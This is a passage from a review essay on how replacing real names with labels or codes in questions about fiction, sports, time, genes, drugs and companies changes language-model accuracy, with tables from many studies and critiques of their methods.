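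A small effect may mean that a model is ignoring characters' names rather than following the characters well. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) asked models about the outfits of characters in *The Big Bang Theory*, *Friends* and *Castle*, then changed the character's name in the question but kept the same video and answer options. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so the answer should usually change. Three open models changed their answers in only 4 to 31% of cases. Such a model might do equally well with real and invented names because it doesn't identify which character the question is about.

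### Characters recognisable without their names

*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what a character in a novel or play will do next. Each of its 17,560 questions gives a profile of the character, some earlier actions and the current scene, then lists one real action and three invented ones. In the standard version, which hides titles and names, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.3%, and a copy trained on examples of characters' behaviour scored 80.2%.

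Supplying the titles and names raised every model's accuracy. The three models trained by Gao and colleagues gained 0.51 to 1.82 points, less than the untrained models gained. The training may therefore have taught models to rely more on the profile and the scene. The training also improved accuracy on books outside the training set, where the trained copy of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 80.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original.

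However, the anonymous questions do not fully hide the characters. One describes a cold, solitary man who despised Christmas, has vowed to change, and is waiting for a clerk who arrives eighteen and a half minutes late. He is obviously Ebenezer Scrooge, and a model that knows *A Christmas Carol* could choose the pay rise for the clerk without using the profile. Role-playing tests can have the same weakness. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) hides the name of the character the model must play, but its example of a masked profile still names Ron and Hermione among the character's friends.

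If a model can recognise a character without the name, the gain from restoring the name understates how much the model relies on memory. But Qwen-2.5-7B chose the option in which Scrooge punishes the clerk, so a model may not recall or use the ending of even a famous story.

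## Player and team names in sports and career questions

Sports records seem ideal for testing reasoning. The rules are public, reporters log the events in order, and anyone can check a total by adding up the points. The records are also plentiful. For *SportsMetrics* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), researchers collected running accounts of 28,492 games from the NBA (basketball) and 5,867 from the NFL (American football), and used the official totals as a ready-made answer key.

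Sports records are full of famous people, and newspapers publish the results. Hu and colleagues say that models cannot easily memorise play-by-play accounts, which is plausible for a missed shot in the second quarter but less so for a final score. In a later paper, *Can Large Language Models do Analytical Reasoning?* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers suggested that outliers in one experiment came from final scores in news reports the models were trained on. Asking for forecasts of future matches avoids published results, but the training data still contains information about the teams.

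Some questions test what a model knows about a named person. *ThinkSum* (2022) describes a "sports understanding" task in which the model judges whether a made-up sentence pairing a professional athlete with an action from some sport is plausible. "Lionel Messi hit a home run" is implausible because Messi doesn't play baseball, but replacing his name with "Player A" would make the sentence impossible to judge. Measuring how much names help with reasoning requires a task in which the text supplies everything else the model needs.

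### The same basketball quarters with and without names

Suppose a language model must count points from a game account. The account lists Alec Burks and Jalen Duren as Detroit Pistons players and Zach LaVine as a Chicago Bulls player, then gives three plays.

> Burks makes a three-pointer. LaVine makes a three-pointer. Duren dunks.

A dunk is worth two points, so the Pistons have five points and the Bulls have three. The scores are the same if the players are called Player-1, Player-2 and Player-3 and the teams Team-1 and Team-2. But with the real names, a model may have learned in training that LaVine played for the Bulls, so it can answer without using the list.

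Few studies seem to have tested models on the same sports questions with and without names. Hu and colleagues did this using the quarters of 100 NBA games. An average quarter had about 18 players and 116 plays, 29 of which scored. They asked five models from 2023 to work out step by step how many points each team scored, and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Names in the account | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
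|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 40.47% | 16.96% | 4.84% | 2.60% | 2.37% |
| Teams masked | 40.84% | 14.73% | 3.06% | 3.22% | 2.10% |
| Players masked | 32.30% | 18.56% | 2.58% | 2.85% | 2.35% |
| Both masked | 28.58% | 15.84% | 3.79% | 1.60% | 2.84% |

With both player and team names masked, GPT-4's score fell by 11.89 points, or 29%. Each of its scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points on roughly 400 quarters, so the fall is probably not chance. Claude's changes are small enough to be noise. The other three models got so few quarters right with the real names that masking could hardly lower their scores. The evidence for a name effect therefore comes only from GPT-4, and several generations of models have been released since.

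GPT-4 probably had not memorized the quarter scores. Recalling a score takes no step-by-step reasoning, yet without such reasoning it got only 4.08% of the totals right. Knowledge of the players more likely explains why real names helped, since masking only the players lowered accuracy by 8 points, while masking only the teams made no difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that familiar names bring in the model's internal knowledge and narrow what it predicts next.

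The labels may also have made the task harder. A model had to track about 18 players whose labels differed only by a number while adding up points from a text full of other numbers, such as distances and clock times. A version with ordinary invented names would have helped separate this problem from the loss of knowledge about the players.

With names masked, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 sometimes supplied a team name and reasoned as if that team were playing. Hu and colleagues report that these models did about as well as before, or better, while GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which supplied no team names, did much worse. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because Gemini Pro lost only one point and two of the three models that named teams scored close to zero throughout. The paper also doesn't report whether the supplied names were correct, which would help show whether the models had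 re-identified the teams or just made up names.

### Players on the wrong team

A test can also keep a real name and attach false information to it, as in the altered Messi passage. SportsMetrics moves two players from each team to the opposing team's roster but leaves the play-by-play record unchanged. If LaVine is now listed as a Piston, his three-pointer counts for Detroit, but a model that relies on its memory of his career will still give the points to Chicago.

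The table shows how far, on average, each model's answer was from a team's correct total for the whole game. A basketball team usually scores between 100 and 120 points.

| Model | Real teams | Two players from each team swapped | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 9.45 | 13.53 | +4.08 |
| Gemini Pro | 17.62 | 17.78 | +0.16 |
| Claude 2.1 | 21.73 | 17.12 | −4.61 |
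| GPT-4 | 25.17 | 39.91 | +14.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.77 | 53.98 | −16.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.53 | 70.69 | −2.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 94.34 | 88.25 | −6.09 |

Four of the seven models did better after the swap, which is hard to explain if they were relying on the players' real teams. But the swap is a weak test of that. If the two departing Pistons scored 30 points between them and the two arriving Bulls scored 24, a model that ignored the swap would be wrong by only 6 points, and most of these models already made much larger errors. GPT-4's increase may not come from the names either, since 79% of its answers on game statistics contained zeros or blanks instead of totals.

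Hu and colleagues also gave some players the names of science-fiction characters and found that every model did worse. They suggest that models may use familiar names to guess a team's score instead of analysing the plays. However, the paper describes the experiment inconsistently, introducing it as a test on American football games but explaining the result in terms of basketball players. It also says that the play-by-play texts stayed unchanged. If so, the list might have Han Solo playing for the Bulls while the plays still mentioned LaVine, and no reader could tell whose points they were. Accuracy could then have fallen entirely because of this missing information.

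### Games that never took place

A language model can't answer questions about an invented game by remembering the result. *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces SportsGen, a program that writes synthetic basketball games. It gives each team the ball in turn, picks a plausible sequence of actions, such as a rebound followed by a missed shot, and describes each action with a sentence template. It also records the points, so the correct answer is always known.

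Models scored lower on synthetic games than on real ones. When given a whole quarter at once, Claude 3 Opus got 67.20% of team scores right for real games and 54.58% for synthetic ones, while GPT-4o fell from 45.54% to 37.92%. The synthetic games still used real NBA players, so the drop was not an effect of removing names. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the usual style of NBA accounts in training, and that the new templates used more varied wording.

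The names change only in a separate experiment, which compares four versions of the synthetic games:

- **Original:** real players on their real teams.
- **Scrambled:** real players on the wrong teams.
- **Fictional:** invented players' names taken from FIFA.
- **Symbolic:** labels such as "Player 1".

This design could answer the question that the masked quarters left open. If scores dropped in the scrambled version, that would suggest models rely on knowing who plays for whom. If models did well with fictional names but badly with numbered labels, the labels would be causing the errors.

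The experiment gave partial credit, with an answer wrong by *t* points earning 1 − *t*/10 and an answer wrong by 10 or more earning nothing. The paper shows the results in a chart and discusses them only in general terms. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did somewhat worse with the altered names, Claude 3 Opus held up better than GPT-4o, and two weaker models scored too low to support a conclusion. The games never took place, so the losses for GPT-4o and Llama must come from something other than remembered results, such as knowledge about the players or difficulty following the new names.

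### Benchmarks that use labels from the start

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can apply the NBA's rules on salaries and trades, never includes real names. It calls the people and clubs Player A, Team B and so on, to avoid data leakage. The model receives the rules, each player's age, draft year and contract, and each team's total salaries. It must then decide whether a set of proposed deals is legal and, if not, identify the team and the deal that break the rules.

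Letters make good sense as replacements for player and team names in these questions. The contracts are hypothetical, and a model given a star's real name might use a salary from its training data instead of the one in the question. The answer depends on the figures, so a careful reader doesn't need the names.

The 216 basketball problems were hard for the models of the time. Without a worked example, OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model tested, correctly answered 44% of the easiest problems, 47% of the middle group and 24% of the hardest. Models often overlooked a relevant rule or confused two similar ones. Zhou and colleagues include no version with real names, so their results cannot show whether the letters lowered the scores. The letters also don't hide the rules, which come from a public agreement that models may have seen in training.

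Systems that generate football commentary from match videos often use a cruder kind of label, writing [PLAYER], [TEAM], [COACH] or [REFEREE] wherever a name belongs. This is generalisation, so "[PLAYER] passes to [PLAYER]" could describe any pass in the match.

Jin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning*, studied how to restore player names that had been replaced by labels in soccer commentary. They asked three expert commentators to watch clips from five matches and identify the player behind the label, and the experts were right 96.3% of the time. In 84.5% of the correct cases, they used cues such as close-ups and what had just happened in the match, not only the player's movement in wide shots.

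Models were less successful, but far better than chance. On 2,305 clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.6% of the players, and a smaller model that Jin and colleagues trained for the task identified 71.1%. A random guess among the 22 players on the pitch would be right 4.5% of the time. The models had the video, the line-ups and a record of recent events, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they could identify a player from a short text. But they show that a label does little to hide a player's identity when the rest of the match is available.

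A newer benchmark, by a different team, uses labels that suit the question. *Towards Comprehensive Basketball Understanding* (Hu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents 7,980 questions about the 2025–26 NBA season. Of these, 1,200 ask for general facts about players, teams, schedules and statistics, and would make no sense without names. Questions that ask a model to list the events in a video identify the players by shirt colour and number. These labels keep the players apart and come from the video, though anyone with a team list could turn them back into names.

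### Changing the rules of football

A model that cannot identify the players may still have learned about the sport in training. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this prior learning with a simplified penalty shootout. Two sides take five shots each, every hit earns a point, and the side with more points wins. In the variants, which still require only counting, a miss earns the point, the lower score wins, or the players shoot a net into a ball.

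The paper tested 14 models on 100 matches under each set of rules. Both reasoning models answered every question correctly. Seven other models, which the paper classes as expensive, averaged 93.7% under the normal rules and 84.6% when misses counted. Gemma 2 27B, a downloadable Google model, fell from 81% to 48%.

A short calculation helps to interpret that fall. If misses count but a model keeps counting hits, it will name the wrong winner in every match except a tie. Each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, so the chance of a tie is

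C(10, 5)/2<sup>10</sup> = 252/1024 ≈ 24.6%.

A model that always applied the normal rules would therefore score about 25%. Gemma's 48% is roughly halfway between 25% and its score in the normal game, as one would expect if it sometimes applied the normal rules. GPT-4.1 mini's results suggest a similar habit, since it scored 78% when the lower score won and 100% in every other version.

The errors could also have a cause other than habit, such as miscounting. When the prompt included three worked examples, Gemma's accuracy in the game where misses counted dropped to 7%, which is lower than it would have scored by always following the normal rules. Albright and colleagues also found that models tended to be less confident when they were wrong, but they accept that this does not establish a bias towards the real game.

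The sides in these shootouts had names such as Team A, Team 1 or Adam. The published results do not give separate scores for each type of name, and no version used famous players, so the experiment measures the effect of unfamiliar rules, not of names. It is relevant to name removal because masking names leaves a model's knowledge of the rules intact, so the model can still use what it knows about football to answer a question about Player A's hat-trick.

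### Who was the coach before E5?

Career questions, such as "Which team did he play for in 2010?", have the same structure as the Messi question and carry the same risk that a model will answer from memory.

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the risk with a list of Chelsea's head coaches. Mauricio Pochettino, who started in July 2023, is listed first, followed by Graham Potter, who left in April 2023. Frank Lampard is further down the list, but he was the coach before Pochettino because the second of his two spells in charge ran from April to June 2023. Google's Gemini Advanced identified Lampard correctly when the list used real names. When the labels E1 to E5 replaced the names, it was asked who came before E5 (Pochettino) and answered E4 (Potter) instead of E2 (Lampard).

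Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that models may rely on remembered facts to solve problems about time. That may be true, but the labels were also misleading. The coaches were numbered in the order they first took charge, so "before E5" suggested E4. This is the same flaw as the alphabet shortcut in the Messi question, except that here it leads to the wrong answer. One pair of answers from one model is also only an illustration and can't be used to estimate how much names matter.

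Xiong and colleagues replaced real names with other names, rather than numbered labels, in TGQA, a set of questions about time based on YAGO11k, a database of real-world facts. According to Fatemi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave every entity a new name that suited its type and did not already appear in the database. They object that a model might still guess the original entity from the surrounding facts, and that GPT-3.5 could introduce errors when it copied those facts.

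They also object that a name missing from the database may still belong to a real person. Suppose the software renamed a nineteenth-century painter James Milner. A passage about his portraits of the 1870s would then conflict with what a model has learned about the footballer of that name, and the test-maker would have inadvertently replaced one source of outside knowledge with another. Checking new names against a database prevents this only if the database covers everyone the model has learned about.

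Fatemi and colleagues therefore built their own questions about time from synthetic entities. Software generates a network of entities and gives each relation between them a start and an end date. A question might read "Which entity was the R17 of E69 in 1932?" instead of "Which team did he play for in 2010?" The labels hide the relation as well as the names, so a model cannot rely on facts about football careers, such as that a player usually has one club at a time.

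The benchmark has 2,800 of these questions, divided equally among seven kinds of network. The table gives the accuracy of three models on three of those kinds. In a star, one entity is connected to all the others, much as a player is connected to a series of clubs. In a complete network, every entity is connected to every other. The last row uses facts from Wikidata, a public database, with generic labels in place of the real names and relations.

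| Network | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.00% | 40.25% | 52.50% |
| Star | 59.50% | 80.25% | 74.25% |
| Wikidata facts, labels only | 68.75% | 92.00% | 87.50% |

GPT-4 Turbo could evidently answer most questions about real-world facts without seeing any names. Its accuracy also varied by almost 52 points between networks, although none contained real names. That is more than four times GPT-4's drop when names were removed from the basketball quarters.

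If a model scores lower on synthetic facts than on real careers, that is poor evidence that the real names helped it, because the two sets of facts may also differ in structure. A fair comparison would change only the names and keep every date and connection the same. The Wikidata facts would suit this well, since each label stands for an entity whose real name is known.

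## Gene, drug and company names that compete with the data

An AI agent's interpretation of a table of gene activity should change when the table changes. But the model's training data usually includes text about the genes, and the model may answer from that instead of from the table. The same can happen with tables of company accounts and texts about drugs. Hiding the names sometimes improves a model's behaviour in these tasks.

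### Three altered versions of each dataset

The agent that named a gene Zhang and Li had deleted was part of a larger experiment. They took multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Only 22 of its 193 discovery questions can be answered with a single statistic computed from the supplied data. They excluded four of those because the data don't support the official answer, which left 18.

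For each question, they fixed the statistic in advance and made three altered versions of the data:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors, but left the evidence as it was.
- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence for the right answer, for instance by deleting a gene or a group of patients.
- **Reversed:** they changed the data to support a different option, for instance by swapping the values of two genes.

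They then recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. In an early trial, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

The question about the deleted gene is which of PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7 identified endothelial cells in human hamstring tendon. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original data. The withdrawn version has no PECAM1, so the data no longer settle the question. In the reversed version, the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 are swapped in every cell, so the data support PAX7. The table shows the answers from all 16 runs, including one by Biomni, a biomedical agent that used Claude Sonnet 5.

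| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (3), Claude Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were right on the original data, so accuracy was 100%. Zhang and Li's stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts to the withdrawn data and follows the reversed data:

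EGA = Pr[*a*(*E*) = *k* and (*a*(*E<sub>w</sub>*) ≠ *a*(*E*) or flag(*E<sub>w</sub>*)) and *a*(*E<sub>r</sub>*) = *k*′].

*E*, *E<sub>w</sub>* and *E<sub>r</sub>* are the original, withdrawn and reversed data, and *a* is the agent's answer on each. *k* is the benchmark's answer, and *k*′ is the answer the reversed data support. A flag is an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer.

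Only the three Haiku runs meet all the conditions, so EGA on this question is 3/16, or about 19%. Haiku still chose PECAM1 after the deletion because it had to choose something, but it warned that the data were not enough to determine the answer. The benchmark's own scoring gave full marks to all 16 runs after the deletion. After the swap, it gave full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the new data and none to the five that followed them.

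### High accuracy without the data

Over all 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it, so the data added only 12 points. Their average EGA was 41%. The table also includes the two GPT models, which had similar results.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
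| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, though with so few agents the reversed ranking could be chance. Some of Haiku's lead also comes from changing its answer after the withdrawal without giving a warning. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of EGA that requires the warning.

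These low scores don't always mean that an agent relied on memory. A scientist might reasonably distrust data in which a muscle stem-cell gene appears to mark blood vessels. In one run, Sonnet found that a well-known gene for the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, decided that its column "looks mis-annotated", and kept the textbook answer. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, agents followed it only slightly more often than average (67% against 61%).

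A second difficulty is that EGA gives no credit for elimination unless the agent adds a warning. An agent that checks three options in the data, finds that none fits and picks the fourth has used the data sensibly, and about a fifth of the correct Claude runs fit this pattern. The forced choice is part of the problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models' credit for the old answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. On reversed data, where the files do support an answer, it fell only from 30% to 21%.

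Using a language model to grade the agent's whole analysis did not solve the problem either, because the grader also had the original answer key. A run that followed the reversed data had only a 0.12 probability of outscoring one that did not. This probability rose to 0.83 when the grader's instructions included a warning that matching the key was not enough.

### The same genes under codes

Zhang and Li tested whether memory was interfering by replacing every gene name in ten questions, and in the accompanying data, with a code such as G21386. They left out a question about "the rod opsin gene" because it describes the gene by its function and would have had no answer once the data contained only codes. The table gives averages for the three Claude models.

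| | Ten questions, names → codes | Nine questions, names → codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% → 27% | 85% → 22% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% → 91% | not reported |
| Followed reversed data | 58% → 93% | 54% → 93% |
| EGA | 39% → 69% | 35% → 65% |

The nine-question column excludes one question that models could still answer 80% of the time without data. The background description was enough for them to identify the study and recall its finding, that genes linked to macular degeneration, an eye disease, are active in the retina's Müller glia. The headline rise from 58% to 93% includes this question, and excluding it makes the rise slightly larger.

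Accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the codes had not made the questions much harder, which makes this one of the cleaner results on name removal. The agents could already analyse the data, and did so more faithfully when they could not identify the genes. EGA stayed well below 93% mainly because agents kept choosing a deleted gene by elimination.

Memory may not be the whole explanation, since codes also hide what a name suggests about a gene's function or family. If memory competes with the data, agents would be expected to follow the reversed data less often in runs where they had answered correctly without data. In the main experiment, they followed it more often, in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. Zhang and Li rightly consider the experiment with codes the more direct test, because it changed only the names.

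They also used four synthetic genetics problems, which give a model little to remember. The Claude models' answers changed in line with the altered data in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Few answers were accurate enough to pass, however, and the agents seemed limited on these problems by the quality of their analysis.

A code can become as familiar as a name if a model sees it often enough. In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a system to name a disease from a DNA sequence and a written question. It scored 0.9725 out of 1 with gene names and 0.9465 with codes, which they take as confirmation that it reasons about biological pathways. But each gene kept the same code in the training and test questions, and if BRCA1 is always gene_1, a model can learn in training that gene_1 goes with breast cancer. DeepMind's researchers avoided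 this in the CNN test by reshuffling the codes for every question.

### Two rankings of the same table

Many analyses have no answer key, so nobody can calculate an EGA for them. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, proposes a simpler check for these cases, an A/B comparison of the same data with and without names:

1. Replace the name of each gene, company or other entity with a consistent code.
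2. Look for other columns that could reveal an identity, and rescale, group or drop them.
3. Shuffle the rows.
4. Give the coded table to a model in a fresh session, and the version with names to the same model in another.
5. Turn the codes back into names and compare the two outputs.

Cuccarese used the method on a system that looks for new cancer drugs. For each of four cancers, Claude was given a table of 100 genes with measurements such as how often each was mutated, and was asked to rank the 20 best drug targets using only the table. In colorectal cancer, it ranked the gene KRAS first when the table showed its name and fifth when the table labeled it Gene_088. With the name visible, Claude justified the choice by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", a fact about existing drugs that was not in the table.

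Replacing the names with codes changed 16% of the top 20 targets on average. In the brain cancer glioblastoma, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th under a code to third under its name, while the more obscure DPP8 fell from third to ninth. The coded and named lists contained the same number of targets with already approved drugs.

The difference was larger for shares. Claude picked the 20 best-value companies from the roughly 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, using financial ratios rescaled to make famous companies harder to spot. Showing it the ticker symbols changed an average of seven picks over five pairs of runs. Cuccarese attributes this to brand recognition, but the two companies that most consistently rose when named were the health insurers Elevance and Cigna, which are not the index's most famous brands.

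It is hard to say how much of this comes from the names, because Cuccarese does not report how much two rankings with real names differ. Two runs could easily differ in a few places near the bottom of a top 20, and the cancer results come from one pair of runs per cancer. In Zhang and Li's experiment, by contrast, repeated runs of the Claude agents on the original data agreed 98% of the time, so random variation cannot explain the changes they found.

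The coded version may also have hidden the genes less well than intended. Cuccarese points out that a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, yet the model cited a rate of 42.1% for Gene_088. A second summary of the model's reasoning gives 38% and mentions a hotspot at codon 12, the best-known site of KRAS mutations. That hotspot is not among the seven measurements listed for each gene, so either the table contained more than the paper describes or the model had identified the gene.

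Cuccarese's comparison is meant to show how much an answer depends on the names, and Cuccarese does not claim that the coded rankings are better. A researcher choosing a target would want to know that drugs blocking KRAS exist, and can use the comparison to decide whether that knowledge belongs in the analysis.

### Company names and the distraction effect

An earlier finance study could use share prices to measure whether names helped or hurt. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, ignoring trading costs.

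Glasserman and Lin worried that GPT-3.5's training data already covered what happened after each headline. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news. A model that has memorized Google's poor results that quarter may label it bad news, which they call look-ahead bias. A model that has memorized only that Google did well in 2019 may label it good news. They call this the distraction effect, where general knowledge about a company interferes with judging the text.

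To remove both, they replaced the company's name and its main products with "Blahblahblah". The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent). GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included the outcomes from the first period but not the second.

| Headlines | With names | Names replaced | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
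| Thomson Reuters, same period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

In the first period, replacing the names raised returns for both sets of headlines. Glasserman and Lin reason that look-ahead bias, or prior knowledge of the outcome, can only have helped the version with names. Since that version still did worse, the distraction effect must have lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. The distraction effect was clearest for the large companies in the Thomson Reuters set, which probably appeared most often in GPT-3.5's training data.

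The evidence for this inference is mixed. Only one of the four differences is significant at the usual 5% level, and for web headlines in the second period the names seemed to help. Glasserman and Lin also suggest that names made the model overconfident. When only the version with names took a position on a web headline and was wrong, it lost 242 basis points on average, compared with 97 when only the version without names did so. But the mistakes made without names were about 12 times as common, so their total losses were nearly five times as large. Overconfidence better explains the Thomson Reuters results, where the mistakes made with names were both larger and more frequent.

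The lasting contribution is the idea that a name can make a model worse at reading the text it is given, although GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and replacing names can remove useful information or fail to hide the company.

### Brand names and generic names

Cuccarese makes an exception for names that carry information, such as drug names ending in "-mab", which marks a type of antibody. Replacing such a name with a code removes medical information as well as the drug's identity. Using another real name for the same drug seems safer.

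In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names, such as acetaminophen, with brand names, such as Tylenol, in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those where a brand sold only as a skin cream was now given by drip. This left 726 questions.

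Of the 23 models tested, 21 did worse with brand names, and the average loss was about 4 points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.64% to 69.71%, and GPT-4o from 90.36% to 87.42%. The table lists GPT-3.5 at 97.29% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o, so some of the commercial models' scores may be wrong.

The larger models could match brand and generic names for the same drug with more than 97% accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised exam questions instead of reasoning about them. They found text from 99.21% of the MedQA test questions in Dolma, a public collection of training text, but from only 34.13% of the MedMCQA questions. If memorised wording were the main cause, the losses should have been larger on MedQA, but they were larger on MedMCQA. This may be because a model that has memorised a question very well can still recall the answer after one word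 changes, but then a small loss would not be evidence of good reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that brand names are rarer. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. The rarer name may make the facts harder to recall, as with the game titles in Che and Li's experiment.

Generic names also contain clues that brand names often lack. A medical student who has never heard of atenolol can tell from "-olol" that it is a beta blocker, but couldn't tell that from its brand name, Tenormin. Some of the loss may therefore come from removing a clue that careful human readers also use.

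### Drug classes read from the ending

Models rely heavily on these endings. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up drug names by attaching real endings to invented stems, such as "dimicillin". Models often described them as real drugs of the matching class, and some even accepted "tablecillin". Models were more cautious with names such as "dimiglimto", whose ending is also invented.

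To find out how much the ending matters for a real drug, Mo and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to the right description under different names. The share due to the ending is

(*p*<sub>ending</sub> − *p*<sub>neither</sub>) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − *p*<sub>neither</sub>),

averaged over ten invented variants. Suppose a model gives the right description of ampicillin a probability of 0.9, of dimicillin 0.7, and of dimiglimto 0.1. The ending then accounts for 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of what the model appears to know about ampicillin.

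Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) summarises a test of Olmo 3, the institute's own model, on 653 real drugs. Depending on the task, the model showed little sign of specific knowledge about 51 to 59% of the drugs, and the ending of the drug's name seemed to determine its answer for another 12 to 18%. These figures come from a small version of the model, so a larger one may know much more about individual drugs.

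The models' explanations rarely mentioned the ending. Qwen2.5-7B chose the matching description for 41 of 70 invented drugs, but only eight of those 41 explanations referred to it. Relying on the ending also caused errors about real drugs, as when Olmo gave antazoline the mechanism of naphazoline.

Names of traditional Chinese medicines can mislead models more directly, because they don't follow a standard system. In Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, models tended to take ingredients from a medicine's name or list common herbs such as liquorice. When asked whether a list of ingredients was right, they scored around 50%, about the same as guessing. Supplying relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia raised the score to 82% without hiding the names.

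### Trials of ladders and heroin

Models can also follow supplied evidence too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 203 questions about the results of medical trials, along with the relevant trial reports. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name, in both the questions and the reports, with an invented word, an unsuitable medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance.

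The models mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when a ladder or heroin replaced the real treatment. One model's reasoning suggested that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. Instructions to be sceptical made the models choose "uncertain" somewhat more often, but no model's average increase over the real treatments reached 13 percentage points. Without the reports, the models gave more sceptical answers about the strange treatments, so they had encoded relevant information but did not use it when given a report.

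This looks like the opposite of what Zhang and Li found, perhaps because the tasks differ. A trial report states its result in words, so the model only has to repeat it, whereas Zhang and Li's agents had to calculate the result from raw data and then choose among genes they recognised. Wang and Song's models also followed texts that plainly contradicted the facts of a celebrity's life, but one of them filled gaps in the texts from memory. Names may therefore matter most when the evidence is incomplete or takes work to extract, although none of the studies varied these factors while keeping everything else the same.

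## What a fall in accuracy after name removal proves

Researchers often take a fall in accuracy after name removal as a sign that a model had been relying on memory. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes the general form of this reasoning, the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis. If a model has memorised a text, even small changes to it should make performance drop abruptly, while a model that can handle such texts without memorising them should decline gradually. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's ability to complete a text fell suddenly for a Shakespeare poem and gradually for a recent BBC article.

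The hypothesis concerns random damage to a text, such as altered characters. Name removal is a more deliberate change, and it can lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Four causes of a fall

The table shows how four possible causes of a fall in accuracy apply to the question "Which club did Messi join after Barcelona?" The last column covers a new question about an invented player. No model can have seen that question or have any facts about the player to remember.

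| Cause | Example | Possible with an invented player? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | The model no longer retrieves the test item or Messi's career | No |
| Lost information | The same blank replaces every club, so nobody can tell them apart | Yes |
| Unfamiliar names | The model mixes up Club B and Club D while comparing dates | Yes |
| Faulty grading | The model correctly answers "Club B", but the grader accepts only "Paris Saint-Germain" | Yes |

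Several causes can lower accuracy on the same test, and a single pair of scores shows only their combined effect. Lost recall can involve either contamination, where the model has seen the test questions before, or knowledge about the named entities, and telling the two apart takes different comparisons. Checking that each altered question still has an answer catches the worst cases of lost information, such as the masked question about Nobel laureates in an unnamed continent. A drop in accuracy caused by unfamiliar names is harder to detect, because the question is still sound.

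### What unfamiliar names cost people

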